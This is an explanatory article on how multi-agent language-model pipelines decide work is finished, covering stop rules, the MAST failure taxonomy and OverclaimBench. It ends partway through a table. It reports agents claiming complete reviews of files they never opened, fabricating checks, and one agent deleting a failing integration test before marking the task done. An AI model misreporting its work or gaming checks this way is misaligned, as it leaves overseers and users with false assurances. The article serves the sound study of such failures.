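# Premature termination and unchecked verification in multi-agent language-model pipelines

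## How a pipeline decides that work is finished

A multi-agent pipeline is a set of AI agents that pass work and messages to one another to complete one task. Each agent consists of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a set of tools that the model uses in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as reading a file or querying a database. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. Developers use pipelines for programming, research and other long jobs.

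Most pipelines have an orchestrator, subagents, a verifier and a harness. The orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, splits the task, assigns the pieces, reads the reports and decides what happens next. A subagent carries out one piece and reports back. A verifier accepts or rejects another agent's work, and may be a second language model or an ordinary test program. The harness is the software around the models that runs the tools, passes the messages and ends the run. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many failures that appear to come from the model start elsewhere in the system.

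*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) says developers split work this way to break a task into parts, run the parts at the same time, and keep each agent's context separate, among other reasons. A model's context window is all the text it can take into account at once, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool results. A few long logs can fill much of it. *Create custom subagents*, in the manual for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, therefore recommends a subagent for any side task that would flood the main conversation with material nobody will need again. The subagent works in its own window and returns only a summary. In Anthropic's research system, which the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog, a lead agent starts several subagents that search in parallel and condense what they find.

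A summary saves space by leaving things out, including the tool results that would let the orchestrator check the summary.

### From assignment to acceptance

Suppose a company asks a pipeline to move twelve database tables to a new server and then delete the old ones. The orchestrator instructs a subagent to migrate the tables and report back. From then on, the orchestrator's only information about the database comes from messages, unless its developers have given it a tool to inspect the database directly.

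The subagent's model requests a command to copy a table, the harness runs it and adds the output to the model's context, and the process repeats for the next table. The subagent has more direct information about the database than any other agent in the pipeline, but only from the output of the commands it ran, at the time it ran them. The harness can store the same output in the trajectory, the full record of the run, without interpreting it.

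According to Anthropic's *agent loop* documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude, the loop runs until the model produces a reply with no tool call. In the documentation's four-turn example, the model runs a test suite and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one and reruns the tests, and then ends the run by writing in plain text that the tests pass. In the invented migration, the model ends the run after nine tables with the plain-text reply "Migration complete."

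This sentence is the completion report. The harness puts it in a result message with a status field. In Anthropic's kit, the status "success" means that the run ended normally because the model stopped calling tools, rather than crashing or hitting a limit. The basic loop has no step that compares the database with the assignment, though developers can add their own check that runs when the agent finishes.

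In the example, the verifier receives only the report, finds nothing wrong with it, and approves the work. A verifier that could query the new server would count nine tables and reject the migration. The orchestrator now has a report and an approval based only on that report, but no observation of the migration itself. It accepts the work and assigns another subagent to delete the twelve old tables, including three that have no copy. The orchestrator acted reasonably given its inputs, as did the automated controllers that have caused accidents by acting on false sensor signals.

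Jarmak's reference design for coding pipelines stops this path at the acceptance step. A worker's own report can move an attempt only as far as a state called "outcome ready". The work becomes complete when independently observed evidence supports it. In the example, that evidence would be a count of the tables on the new server.

### Stop rules

A pipeline's stop rule determines how much it relies on the model's own claim that the work is finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined where the stop signal comes from in 17 widely used agent frameworks. The model generates the signal in 13 of them, and three compute it from the program's own state or counters. The source in the remaining framework was unclear from its documentation. The researchers chose the frameworks to cover the field, so these counts don't estimate proportions among agents in general, but the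 sample includes kits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

The simplest rule is to stop when an agreed phrase appears in the text. The CAMEL framework, for instance, ends its loop at a set phrase meaning "task done". Other frameworks give the model a tool to call when it has finished, which is the same declaration in a more structured format.

A more common rule, used in Anthropic's kit, is that a reply without a tool call ends the loop. This rule needs no special phrase, but the harness treats a model that pauses to ask a question or describe its plan as having stopped. Wang and colleagues found that in the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent, a text reply with no tool call sets the run's status to "finished". The code defines this status as having completed the task, although it also has a separate "stuck" status that other parts of the program use.

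GitHub's *The agent loop*, a manual page for its Copilot coding agent, describes two separate events. One always fires when the loop ends and means only that the agent has stopped processing. The other is the model's report that the task is fulfilled, and it appears only if the model sends it. An orchestrator that treats the first event as the second mistakes stopping for completion, even if no agent has claimed that the work is finished.

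Ordinary code can also set a status field. LlamaIndex, another framework, lets developers write workflows that end when a step returns a stop event. The field's reliability depends on what sets it. It is evidence about the database if a program sets it after counting twelve tables on the new server, but it is equivalent to a stop phrase if a model fills it in.

A budget ends a run whether or not the work is finished. Anthropic's kit can cap the number of turns or the money spent, and a run that hits either cap returns an error type instead of "success". The cap must leave room for the final reply, because a run that uses its last permitted turn on a tool call ends without a report. Wang and colleagues treat such caps as a backstop that doesn't show whether the task is complete.

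The orchestrator decides when the whole job is finished. If it is a language model, its decision usually passes through one of the same rules, applied one level up. The decision is harder when there is no predefined sequence of steps. Cemri and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the frequent early endings they saw in AppWorld, a system whose agents are arranged in a star around a central agent, with no fixed workflow.

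Wang and colleagues also directly compared three harnesses, using eight models, twelve scripted two-step tasks and six repetitions. Models completed 40.8% of tasks when the harness required a stage marker in their replies and ended the session if the marker was missing. They completed 53.8% under the no-tool-call rule, and 81.1% when the harness checked the state of the environment itself and told the model to continue while steps remained. Completion in this third set-up fell to 40.8% when the message to continue did not also tell the model to fill gaps with default values. The three set-ups differed in their instructions as well as their stop rules, so the differences in completion cannot be attributed to the stop rules alone.

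Most of the unfinished runs involved no false claim that the work was done. Under the marker rule, 22.7% of all runs ended because the marker was missing, and only 1.6% because the model declared completion too soon. Under the no-tool-call rule, 45.5% stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have called a tool, which handed control to a user who had nothing to add.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

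*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines the two possible errors. Premature termination occurs when an agent's last output does not meet the task's end requirements. A "termination miss" occurs when the agent continues reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer. The first definition is based on the output, which works for a question with an answer. A job like the migration has to be checked in the database, because an agent that stops early can output the same "Migration complete" as one that finished.

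Wang and colleagues report an instance of the first error. An agent on a simulated telephone help line had to restore a customer's connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was only 27.5, but the model called its "done" function and the harness stopped the run. In Jarmak's set of 1,750 trajectories covering 50 coding tasks, one of the four models submitted work in every trial, but an external test accepted 44% of it.

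The second error gets less notice because the work still gets done, but it can be just as common. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 simulated household tasks. The models saw only camera images, weren't told whether an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report. The researchers scored the state of the house and the report separately. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the required state almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. When a correct report was also required, their success rates were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 tasks but ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of them, mostly because it kept walking around.

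Newer models can also label finished work as unfinished. On a customer-service benchmark, Wang and colleagues asked models to label each reply with the stage of the task. After the researchers stripped a formatting wrapper from its replies, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right label every time while work was under way. Once the work was done, it chose the right label only 48.1% of the time, and every wrong label named an earlier stage. Some of this looks like reasonable caution, since, excluding hand-offs to human staff, the model withheld "completed" in all 42 cases where the customer had not yet confirmed the fix.

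Any stop rule that works from incomplete evidence has to set a threshold for how much evidence is enough. Raising the threshold rejects more unfinished work, but it also tends to reject more finished work. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, measured this tradeoff on 36 synthetic data tasks, each with one finished version and eight versions containing a planted fault. A critic with permissive shortcuts accepted 252 of the 288 faulty versions as complete, along with all 36 finished ones. A language model that read the full trajectory accepted only 56 faulty versions, but it also rejected 18 of the 36 finished ones.

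Chen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they told the models whether an object was out of reach or a path was blocked. The share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share in which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points. Its rate of full success rose by 0.9 points. With the same information, Gemini 3.1 Pro made both errors less often and its rate of full success rose by 13 points, so the trade-off is only a tendency.

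Better evidence about the work seems to avoid the trade-off between stopping too early and stopping too late. Liu's own method lets an agent stop only if each claim in its answer points to a valid tool result from which a program can recompute the value, and it made neither error on the same tasks. However, in live runs it used about 4,650 more tokens (the units of text that models process) per run than the existing controller, and someone must specify in advance what a finished answer has to contain. Without that specification, a developer has to choose which error to prefer. GitHub's unattended mode favors continuing over stopping early. If the model stops without declaring the task complete, the harness prompts it to keep working. The prompt also warns against declaring completion too soon, but the loop still ends when the model makes that declaration.

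### Four failures in one migration

The invented migration contains four failures that people often treat as one. The subagent stopped after nine of the twelve tables, which is premature termination. It reported completion, but the end state, here the actual contents of the new server, contradicts that report, so the report is a false success. The report is also an overclaim, because the subagent's trajectory contains only nine copy commands and so shows that it did not do all the work it described. The verifier approved the work without any check that could have exposed the gap, which is unchecked verification.

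Small changes to the story pull them apart.

| Variant of the invented migration | Premature termination | False success | Overclaim | Unchecked verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent copies nine tables and reports "migration complete"; verifier reads the report and approves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subagent copies nine tables and reports that three remain | Yes | No | No | No |
| Subagent runs twelve copy commands, three fail without an error message, and it reports completion; verifier counts the tables and rejects | Yes | Yes | No | No |
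| Subagent copies all twelve tables and adds that it compared row counts, which it never did; verifier compares them itself | No | No | Yes | No |
| Subagent copies all twelve tables and reports so; verifier reads only the report and approves | No | No | No | Yes |

The second variant is the least harmful failure, since the orchestrator can assign the other three tables. In the third, the subagent reported its own actions accurately but was wrong about the database. That run ended before its objective was met, so under these definitions a false success always includes a premature termination, but not the reverse. In the last variant nothing goes wrong this time, so anyone who judges the verifier by its results will find no fault with it.

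Detecting each failure also requires different evidence. Comparing the report with the subagent's trajectory is enough to reveal an overclaim, without querying the database. That comparison would miss the third variant, where only a query to the new server reveals the empty tables. Detecting unchecked verification requires checking whether the verifier's own trajectory contains a tool call that could have returned the answer nine.

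## What the failure taxonomies record

The four failures in the invented migration are easy to tell apart because the story supplies every fact. In a real run, someone has to read the trajectory and work out what went wrong. Researchers do this with a failure taxonomy, a list of defined failure types (or "modes") that an annotator marks as present or absent in each run. Cemri and colleagues built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later studies apply or extend.

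### How researchers built MAST

Six experts read 150 trajectories of programming and mathematics tasks from five frameworks. The trajectories averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Starting without a list of expected failures, they described what they saw, grouped similar descriptions, and stopped when further trajectories produced no new types of failure. They identified fourteen failure modes in three categories: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

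Three annotators then checked whether different people would apply the definitions in the same way. In each of three rounds they labeled five trajectories independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

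A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two annotators would agree on half of the labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94% of them.

The kappa of 0.88 is slightly inflated, since the annotators had just revised the definitions together. A further round on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two frameworks outside the original set, is a better test. The annotators made no more changes to the definitions, and kappa was 0.79.

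Reading thousands of trajectories by hand would take too long, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model definitions of the failure modes and some labeled examples, and it annotated 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks. On a set that experts had also labeled, o1 matched 94% of their labels, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 74%, which is high because most failure modes are absent from most runs. The model found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it marked were not in the experts' labels.

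### What the percentages count

Four of the fourteen modes concern stopping and checking.

| MAST mode | What the annotator marks | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | A task or conversation ends before the agents have met the objectives or exchanged the necessary information | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all of the checking that the result needed | 8.2% |
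| Incorrect verification | The agents fail to validate or cross-check crucial information or decisions adequately | 9.1% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognize that they should stop, and may carry on needlessly | 12.4% |

Premature termination and the two verification modes make up the task-verification category, which accounts for 23.5% of recorded failures. Being unaware of termination conditions, the error of stopping too late, belongs to the system-design category and was twice as common as premature termination. In one mathematics run, an assistant explained several times that the problem lacked the information needed to solve it, but the other agent kept replying "Continue".

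The paper's examples also show where the definitions are unclear. One agent priced 20 fish at $20 by confusing their number with their cost, and no agent caught the mistake. The paper labels this as no or incomplete verification. In another run, one agent calculated that a painter needed 14 more hours, while a second correctly answered 49. The first agent reviewed the second's reasoning, rated its confidence in the review 10 out of 10, agreed that the answer was 49, and then gave 14 as its final answer. This counts as incorrect verification because a check took place but had no effect. Unchecked verification, as in the migration, could fall under either label, depending on whether the annotator regards reading a report as a check.

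MAST has no separate mode for a false completion report. In one case, HyperAgent, a team of coding agents, was fixing a bug in the web framework Flask when its editor agent reported changing a function but had not done so. An executor agent discovered this when a test script failed. The paper classifies the case as premature termination, so MAST's figures don't give the rate of false completion reports.

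The paper's percentages are shares of all the failures that o1 recorded. The paper describes them as the prevalence of each mode, but the fourteen add up to 100, apart from rounding. Shares of runs would have no reason to do so, because one run can show several modes. In 100 runs of MetaGPT, a simulated software company, with the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, o1 marked premature termination in 47, which was only 22% of the 213 failures it recorded in that set.

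The mix of runs also affects the totals. MetaGPT and ChatDev, another simulated software company, supplied 760 of the 1,642 trajectories, AG2, a kit for building agent teams, supplied 597, and AppWorld supplied 30. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much weaker CodeLlama-7b, all well behind the models of late 2026, so the rates are best read as a historical record. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a catalog entry for the released data, lists only 1,242 trajectories. The release probably leaves out the runs with Qwen and CodeLlama, since there were 400 of them, exactly the number missing.

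The percentages above come from the third version of the paper, and earlier versions gave different ones. *Maat* (2026), a paper on automatic checks at handoffs, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because the figures in the latest revision of MAST differ from those in its earlier drafts.

### The same model can stop too early or too late

The mix of failures varies widely between frameworks. Premature termination was frequent in AppWorld's star-shaped team, while HyperAgent mostly repeated steps and verified incorrectly. When Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same programming tasks with GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many task-verification failures but 60–68% fewer failures in the other two categories. The researchers suggest that ChatDev had fewer verification failures because it has separate testing and review phases.

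Their counts for Qwen2.5-Coder contain a sharper contrast, which the paper doesn't discuss.

| Runs out of 100 in which o1 marked the mode | Premature termination | Unaware of termination conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1 | 94 |
| MetaGPT with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47 | 3 |
| ChatDev with CodeLlama-7b | 25 | 97 |
| MetaGPT with CodeLlama-7b | 26 | 76 |

On the same tasks, Qwen almost always failed to stop in one framework and often stopped too soon in the other, so the framework must account for most of the difference. One plausible reason is ChatDev's stop rule, which keeps two agents talking until one of them produces an agreed marker, even if neither ever does. The weaker CodeLlama failed to stop in both frameworks, so the framework doesn't determine which error occurs for every model.

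### Do the same failures occur in successful runs?

A failure that is common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. Cemri and colleagues tested for this in ChatDev and MetaGPT without telling o1 which runs had succeeded. Incorrect verification appeared in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones. For MetaGPT, the figures were 16.7% and 27.8%. Premature termination appeared only in failed runs, in about 5% of them for each framework. These percentages are consistent with 30 runs per framework, in which case the 5% is a single run in each.

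*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to a larger set of runs and found wider gaps. The agents had to find the cause of an IT outage from logs, alerts and other stored data. Each agent worked alone, so any verification was a check on its own diagnosis.

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
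| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Other failure modes did not separate successful runs from failed ones this way. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, and investigating an outage probably involves some repetition.

The companion post *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 runs with Gemini and 105 with each of the other models. On average, the agents found 75.5% of the true causes with Gemini and 12.4% with GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini therefore had few failed runs and GPT-OSS-120B few successful ones, so each model's comparison of failed and successful runs has few cases on one side. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but they also list it among the failures from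 which a run can recover. The table is consistent with both claims, because incorrect verification is much more common in failed runs but also appears in about half of the successful runs of the two weaker models.

The way the label is assigned also accounts for part of its link to the outcome. Confirming a wrong diagnosis is incorrect verification almost by definition, but an annotator has less reason to flag an equally careless check of a correct diagnosis. The gap in the table would then be wider than the difference in how carefully the agents checked.

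Jha and colleagues also list how common each mode was "across our trajectories", but these numbers appear to come from the MAST paper, so they can't serve as a second measurement. They match MAST's shares for all fourteen modes, including 15.7% for step repetition and 9.1% for incorrect verification. Single agents working on IT outages would be unlikely to reproduce fourteen figures from teams that mostly wrote programs and solved mathematics problems. The list also gives 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input, although these agents had no teammates. The comparison of failed and successful runs has no counterpart in the MAST paper and seems to be the researchers' own.

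### Agreement as a stop signal

In some pipelines, agents debate a question and stop when they agree. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates of this kind. Most debates had three, five or seven agents and at most five rounds. If the agents never agreed, a moderator or supervisor usually chose the answer.

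The taxonomy's counterpart to premature termination is premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer too early, or follow the majority, without independently verifying it. It appeared in 59.6% of the failed debates. The most common form, in 32.8%, was "social convergence without verification", where agents treat one another's agreement as evidence. In a rarer form, the group stops even though evidence is missing or nobody has tested the code.

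These labels have better human backing than most. Three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, and the automatic labels matched their settled judgments with an F1 score of 0.84 for the detailed types. (F1 combines the share of human labels that the system found with the share of its own labels that were right, and its maximum is 1.)

Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus about equally often in right and wrong debates when they hid the outcome from the annotator. This comparison used 152 pairs of debates, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and premature consensus appeared in 134 of the 304 debates. In another part of the study, they found it in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. That gap may partly reflect the annotation prompts, since the prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure while the prompt for successful ones hid the outcome.

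The paired comparison used a somewhat stricter definition, and the annotator's two passes agreed on only 81% of debates. It is still the fairer test, because it holds the question constant and the annotator can't see the result. It suggests that groups often agree without checking and are right anyway, as when the verifier in the migration approves finished work without reading it. It also gives reason to suspect that the gap of 66% to 14% for Gemini 3 Flash would shrink in a similar comparison.

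Giving the agents retrieved documents cut the failure rate in these debates from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference, and larger groups were more likely to override a member who started with the correct answer. According to the study, which covers debates, agents that work through files and tools may fail in other ways.

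### Where the errors start

A MAST label describes a symptom. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to trace failures back to their origins. Their opening example is an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The waiting is the visible symptom, but the error began when the agent decided to rename the account instead of searching the staff directory. Two observations along the way showed evidence of the mistake, but the agent reacted to neither.

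The researchers looked for the same elements in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Eighty-eight came from Who&When, a public collection in which people had marked the agent and step responsible for each failure, and seven came from MAST's human-labeled data. For each run, an instance of Anthropic's Claude read the whole trajectory and recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, any evidence against that error, and how the agents responded.

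The errors usually started early, at a median of 18% of the way through the Who&When runs. In 42% of all runs, the error began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. In another 26%, it began with a fabrication. The agent either asserted a fact or a check that it had no basis for, or passed a placeholder, such as a dummy access key, to a tool that then reported success.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent received this evidence but no agent acted on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

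An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents returned to the same loop in another form.

These figures describe only runs that failed. If an agent notices contradicting evidence and corrects the error, the run is more likely to succeed and so be left out of the sample. The study also records only errors that survived to the end, so it was almost inevitable that no response to a recorded error removed it. Agents did repair other errors in the same runs. In 11 runs, the origin that Claude chose came later than the step that people had marked, mostly because the agents had fixed the marked error and a different one had ruined the result. The 88% therefore does not estimate how often agents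 ignore evidence in general. The study does establish that a verifier would have had something to find in most of these failed runs.

Wang and colleagues also asked which controls could have caught each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught it in 74% of the runs, a task contract fixed at the start in 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the environment in 43%. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the assignment or a stop rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These are Claude's judgments about what might have worked, and the researchers didn't rerun any agents with the controls in place.

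Their most secure finding required no annotation. While reading runs of Magentic-One, they noticed that many ended the same way, so they searched the text of all 184 Who&When trajectories for that ending. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the orchestrator crashed. In 25 of those 26, the harness then reported completion by printing a final answer that no agent had produced. Who&When attributes four of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents, most often the web-browsing one. Neither MAST nor the Who&When labels have a category for such a crash.

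The rest of the study relies on one model's reading of older runs, without figures for agreement with human annotators. Claude's choice of origin was within one step of the human-marked step in 59% of the Who&When runs, which is somewhat reassuring, though the two aren't meant to match exactly. The breakdown below depends on the labels for kinds of origin, which were the hardest part of the protocol. The researchers expect that a human check would change some of these labels.

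### What a label can tell a designer

Wang and colleagues assigned MAST modes to the same runs and marked incorrect verification in 44 of them. The errors given that label had five kinds of origin. The right-hand column illustrates each kind using the invented migration, where three of the twelve tables are missing from the new server.

| Origin of the error | Runs | An equivalent in the migration, and what would expose it |
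|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 | The subagent decides that three tables are unnecessary; comparing the new server with the assignment exposes this |
| Fabrication | 16 | The subagent invents a successful final count; asking for the query output exposes this |
| Corrupted handoff | 6 | The orchestrator's message lists only nine tables; comparing it with the company's request exposes this |
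| Misread observation | 4 | The subagent overlooks three error messages; rereading the command output exposes this |
| Defective assignment | 2 | The company's own request lists only nine tables; only the company can correct this |

A designer who knows only that verification was incorrect might add a verifier that counts the tables on the new server and compares the total with the subagent's assignment. That would catch the wrong decision, the fabrication and the overlooked errors. But it would miss a corrupted handoff, because the nine tables on the server would match the nine in the corrupted assignment. The label "premature termination" is no more specific. Wang and colleagues applied it to 22 runs, and the errors in those runs began in 11 combinations of task phase and affected part of the system.

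Finer labels help somewhat. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that don't share a workspace, separates "no re-check" from "filing on unchecked corroboration", both of which correspond to MAST's "no or incomplete verification". It also includes "detection without consequence", which fits the verifier that noticed the simulated distances and approved the gyms anyway. A verifier that relies on unchecked corroboration needs independent evidence, while one that detects a problem without acting on it needs a rule that makes it act.

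Finer distinctions are also harder to apply consistently. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, several model judges given the same final responses and reference answers often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but disagreed about the type of failure. The judges did not see the trajectories, so annotators who read the whole run may do better. Still, when different models label the failures of two systems, differences in the labels may come from the annotators rather than the systems.

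Labels are more dependable for comparing versions of one system when the tasks and the annotator stay the same. Cemri and colleagues used MAST this way in their repair experiments, to see which failures became rarer after each change. Labels can also show whether a pipeline tends to stop too early or too late, which a success rate alone would not reveal. ChatDev and MetaGPT with Qwen, for example, would need opposite corrections.

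## Why subagents report unfinished work as finished

The subagent in the invented migration wrote "Migration complete" after copying nine of the twelve tables. An unclear assignment, a limited budget, a misread tool message, or training that rewarded convincing reports could lead to that report. Some of the clearest real examples come from OverclaimBench, a test that Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review collections of 100 to 519 files, then compared each agent's final report with the files whose contents had appeared in its context.

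### Causes in the assignment and the tools

One OverclaimBench task called for a one-page brief on what a software team should do in its next sprint. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 24 of the 519 files but reported that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" in the backlog. "Evaluated" could mean reading every packet or just filtering an index. Requiring a one-page brief also left unclear when the work was finished, because an agent can write one after reading any number of files.

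Telling models to do all of the work themselves may make them less likely to leave files unopened. Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models worked without subagents in the main test and left at least one file unopened in 280 of their 400 runs. In a second experiment, the researchers told the same models not to use subagents and to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself". The number of incomplete runs fell to 211 of 400, and for Opus 5 alone it fell from 61 to 28 of 100. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Still, the models worked alone both times, so the phrase "all of the work" is a plausible reason for the drop.

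A model that runs out of budget tends to return an error or no report, as when InternVL3.5-38B used up its steps in the household tasks. A false report is more likely when a model stops before it reaches the limit. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model sometimes ends its turn before a long task is done, either by listing what remains, by offering to continue, or because it met an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort settings, where the model thinks less and uses fewer tokens. Such a reply is honest, but the harness still records a normal finish under the no-tool-call rule.

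Other agents stop early and don't disclose it. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 mathematical proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Together they would have filled at most 41% of its context window, and the run ended on its own. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on short interactions led agents to stop early even when they had room to continue. A tight budget in training may therefore still affect a model after the budget is lifted.

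An agent can also mistake a tool's reply for confirmation that a job is finished. Many tools start a job and reply immediately, confirming only that the request arrived. If the migration's copy command puts tables in a queue, the subagent can receive twelve "accepted" messages when the server has copied only nine tables. Agents can make the same mistake with their own work. In five OverclaimBench runs, the agent said in its last message that work was still under way, and the run ended without a review. When the researchers repeated those runs, every agent delivered a review.

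The sprint-planning files included a planted example of this problem, a nightly backup job that reported success although its remote stage hadn't succeeded for weeks. Grok-4.6 reported that it had read all 519 files, but it had opened only 106, and the file that recorded the backup failure wasn't among them. Its brief therefore didn't mention the failure.

In other cases, an agent finishes most of a task and reports the whole task as finished. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a program's integration tests, which check whether its parts work together. The agent deleted a test it had failed to convert. In its reasoning, it noted the deletion, observed that "most of the core functionality remains intact", and decided to mark the task as complete. Its report to the user listed "Integration Tests Converted" with a green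 check mark. A verifier that ran the remaining tests would have missed the problem, because the agent had deleted the test that would have exposed it.

### What OverclaimBench measured

OverclaimBench has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, a release check for a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and the sprint-planning brief. Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection. They tested eight proprietary models in their developers' own command-line software and four downloadable open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

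The researchers measured coverage from tool results instead of asking the agents. They leniently counted a file as opened if at least one line found nowhere else in the collection appeared in the context of the agent or one of its subagents. For each incomplete run, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the delivered report with the list of unopened files and judged whether the agent had disclosed the gap, left it out, or explicitly claimed a complete review.

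Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). Reading selectively can be a sensible way to do a review if the agent discloses it, but the report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. In 52.8% of them the report claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Disclosed the gap | Left out the gap | Claimed a complete review |
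|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
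| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Each of the other models had 100 runs. Grok-4.6 made few explicit claims but usually didn't mention the work it hadn't done, so a count of false statements alone would make its reports look much more reliable than they were. A report can also mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. It had, but compiling a module doesn't put its contents in the model's context, and the agent never opened 85 of them.

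The unread files often contained the planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 42.0% for agents that didn't mention the unread files and 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that disclosed the unread files missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when the evidence for it had appeared in full in their context, and 1.8% of the time when it hadn't. Most of the harm therefore comes from not reading the files, and the false claim removes the user's reason to ask for further review.

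The judge gave the same answer in all eight repetitions for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. When its answers differed, it was mostly over whether an agent had made an explicit claim or merely failed to mention the gap. This consistency doesn't prove that the judge was right, but the coverage figures don't depend on its decisions.

The main limitation is the choice of tasks. There are only five, and the researchers developed them mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. The rates apply to long, demanding reviews and may be much lower in ordinary agent work.

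### Reviews with subagents

In the second experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. They gave three Claude models and the three GPT-5.6 models the same five tasks, with 100 runs per model under each condition, for a total of 1,200. Agents required to delegate had to give subagents substantial parts of the review and combine the findings themselves.

Delegating to subagents made the reviews better. On average, it raised the share of files that agents opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects they reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but agents were less likely to disclose that a review was incomplete when they had used subagents.

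| Model | Misleading reports among incomplete reviews, no subagents | Misleading reports among incomplete reviews, subagents required |
|---|---|---|
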